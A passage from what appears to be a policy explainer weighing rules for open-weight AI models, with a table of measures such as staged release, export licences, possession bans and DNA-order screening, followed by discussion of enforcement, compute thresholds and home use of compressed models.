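| Testing or staged release | Developers of the most capable models | Small models distilled from them may arrive later |
| Checks on large downloads | Sites that host weights | None |
| Checks on large chip rentals | Cloud companies | None |
| Export licences for new weights | Developers in the exporting country | Possibly fewer new foreign models |
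| Ban on government or company use | Agencies and businesses | None, except at work |
| Ban on possession | Everyone | Must delete the model or risk prosecution |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA sellers | None |

A ban on possession is the only rule here that would require the government to look inside people's homes, and is among the hardest to enforce. The AI Act already avoids this by exempting people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users. Its computing limit is far above what was used to train most models that people run at home. With 3 billion active weights, Qwen 3.5 Flash would need over 500 trillion tokens of training to reach it.

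The line between large and small models is less clear than the table suggests. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, or about 2.3 bits per weight. Some expensive desktop computers have that much, so a few enthusiasts can run a heavily compressed copy at home. A rule on publishing GLM-5.3's successor would affect them only by denying them the new model, and would not require anyone to take away the copies they already have.

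The harder case will be a model that fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card and can do what worried people about GLM-5.3. A limit based on tested abilities would cover it, unlike one based on computing power or file size, but would also keep it from the people who most want a model they can run at home. Legislators could still apply the rule only to the developer who first publishes the model, not to its users. Right-to-compute laws like Montana's would not block such a federal rule.

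A rule against releasing dangerous models would work only until a developer it didn't cover released a similar model. That will probably happen sooner with small models, because more companies can afford to train them.
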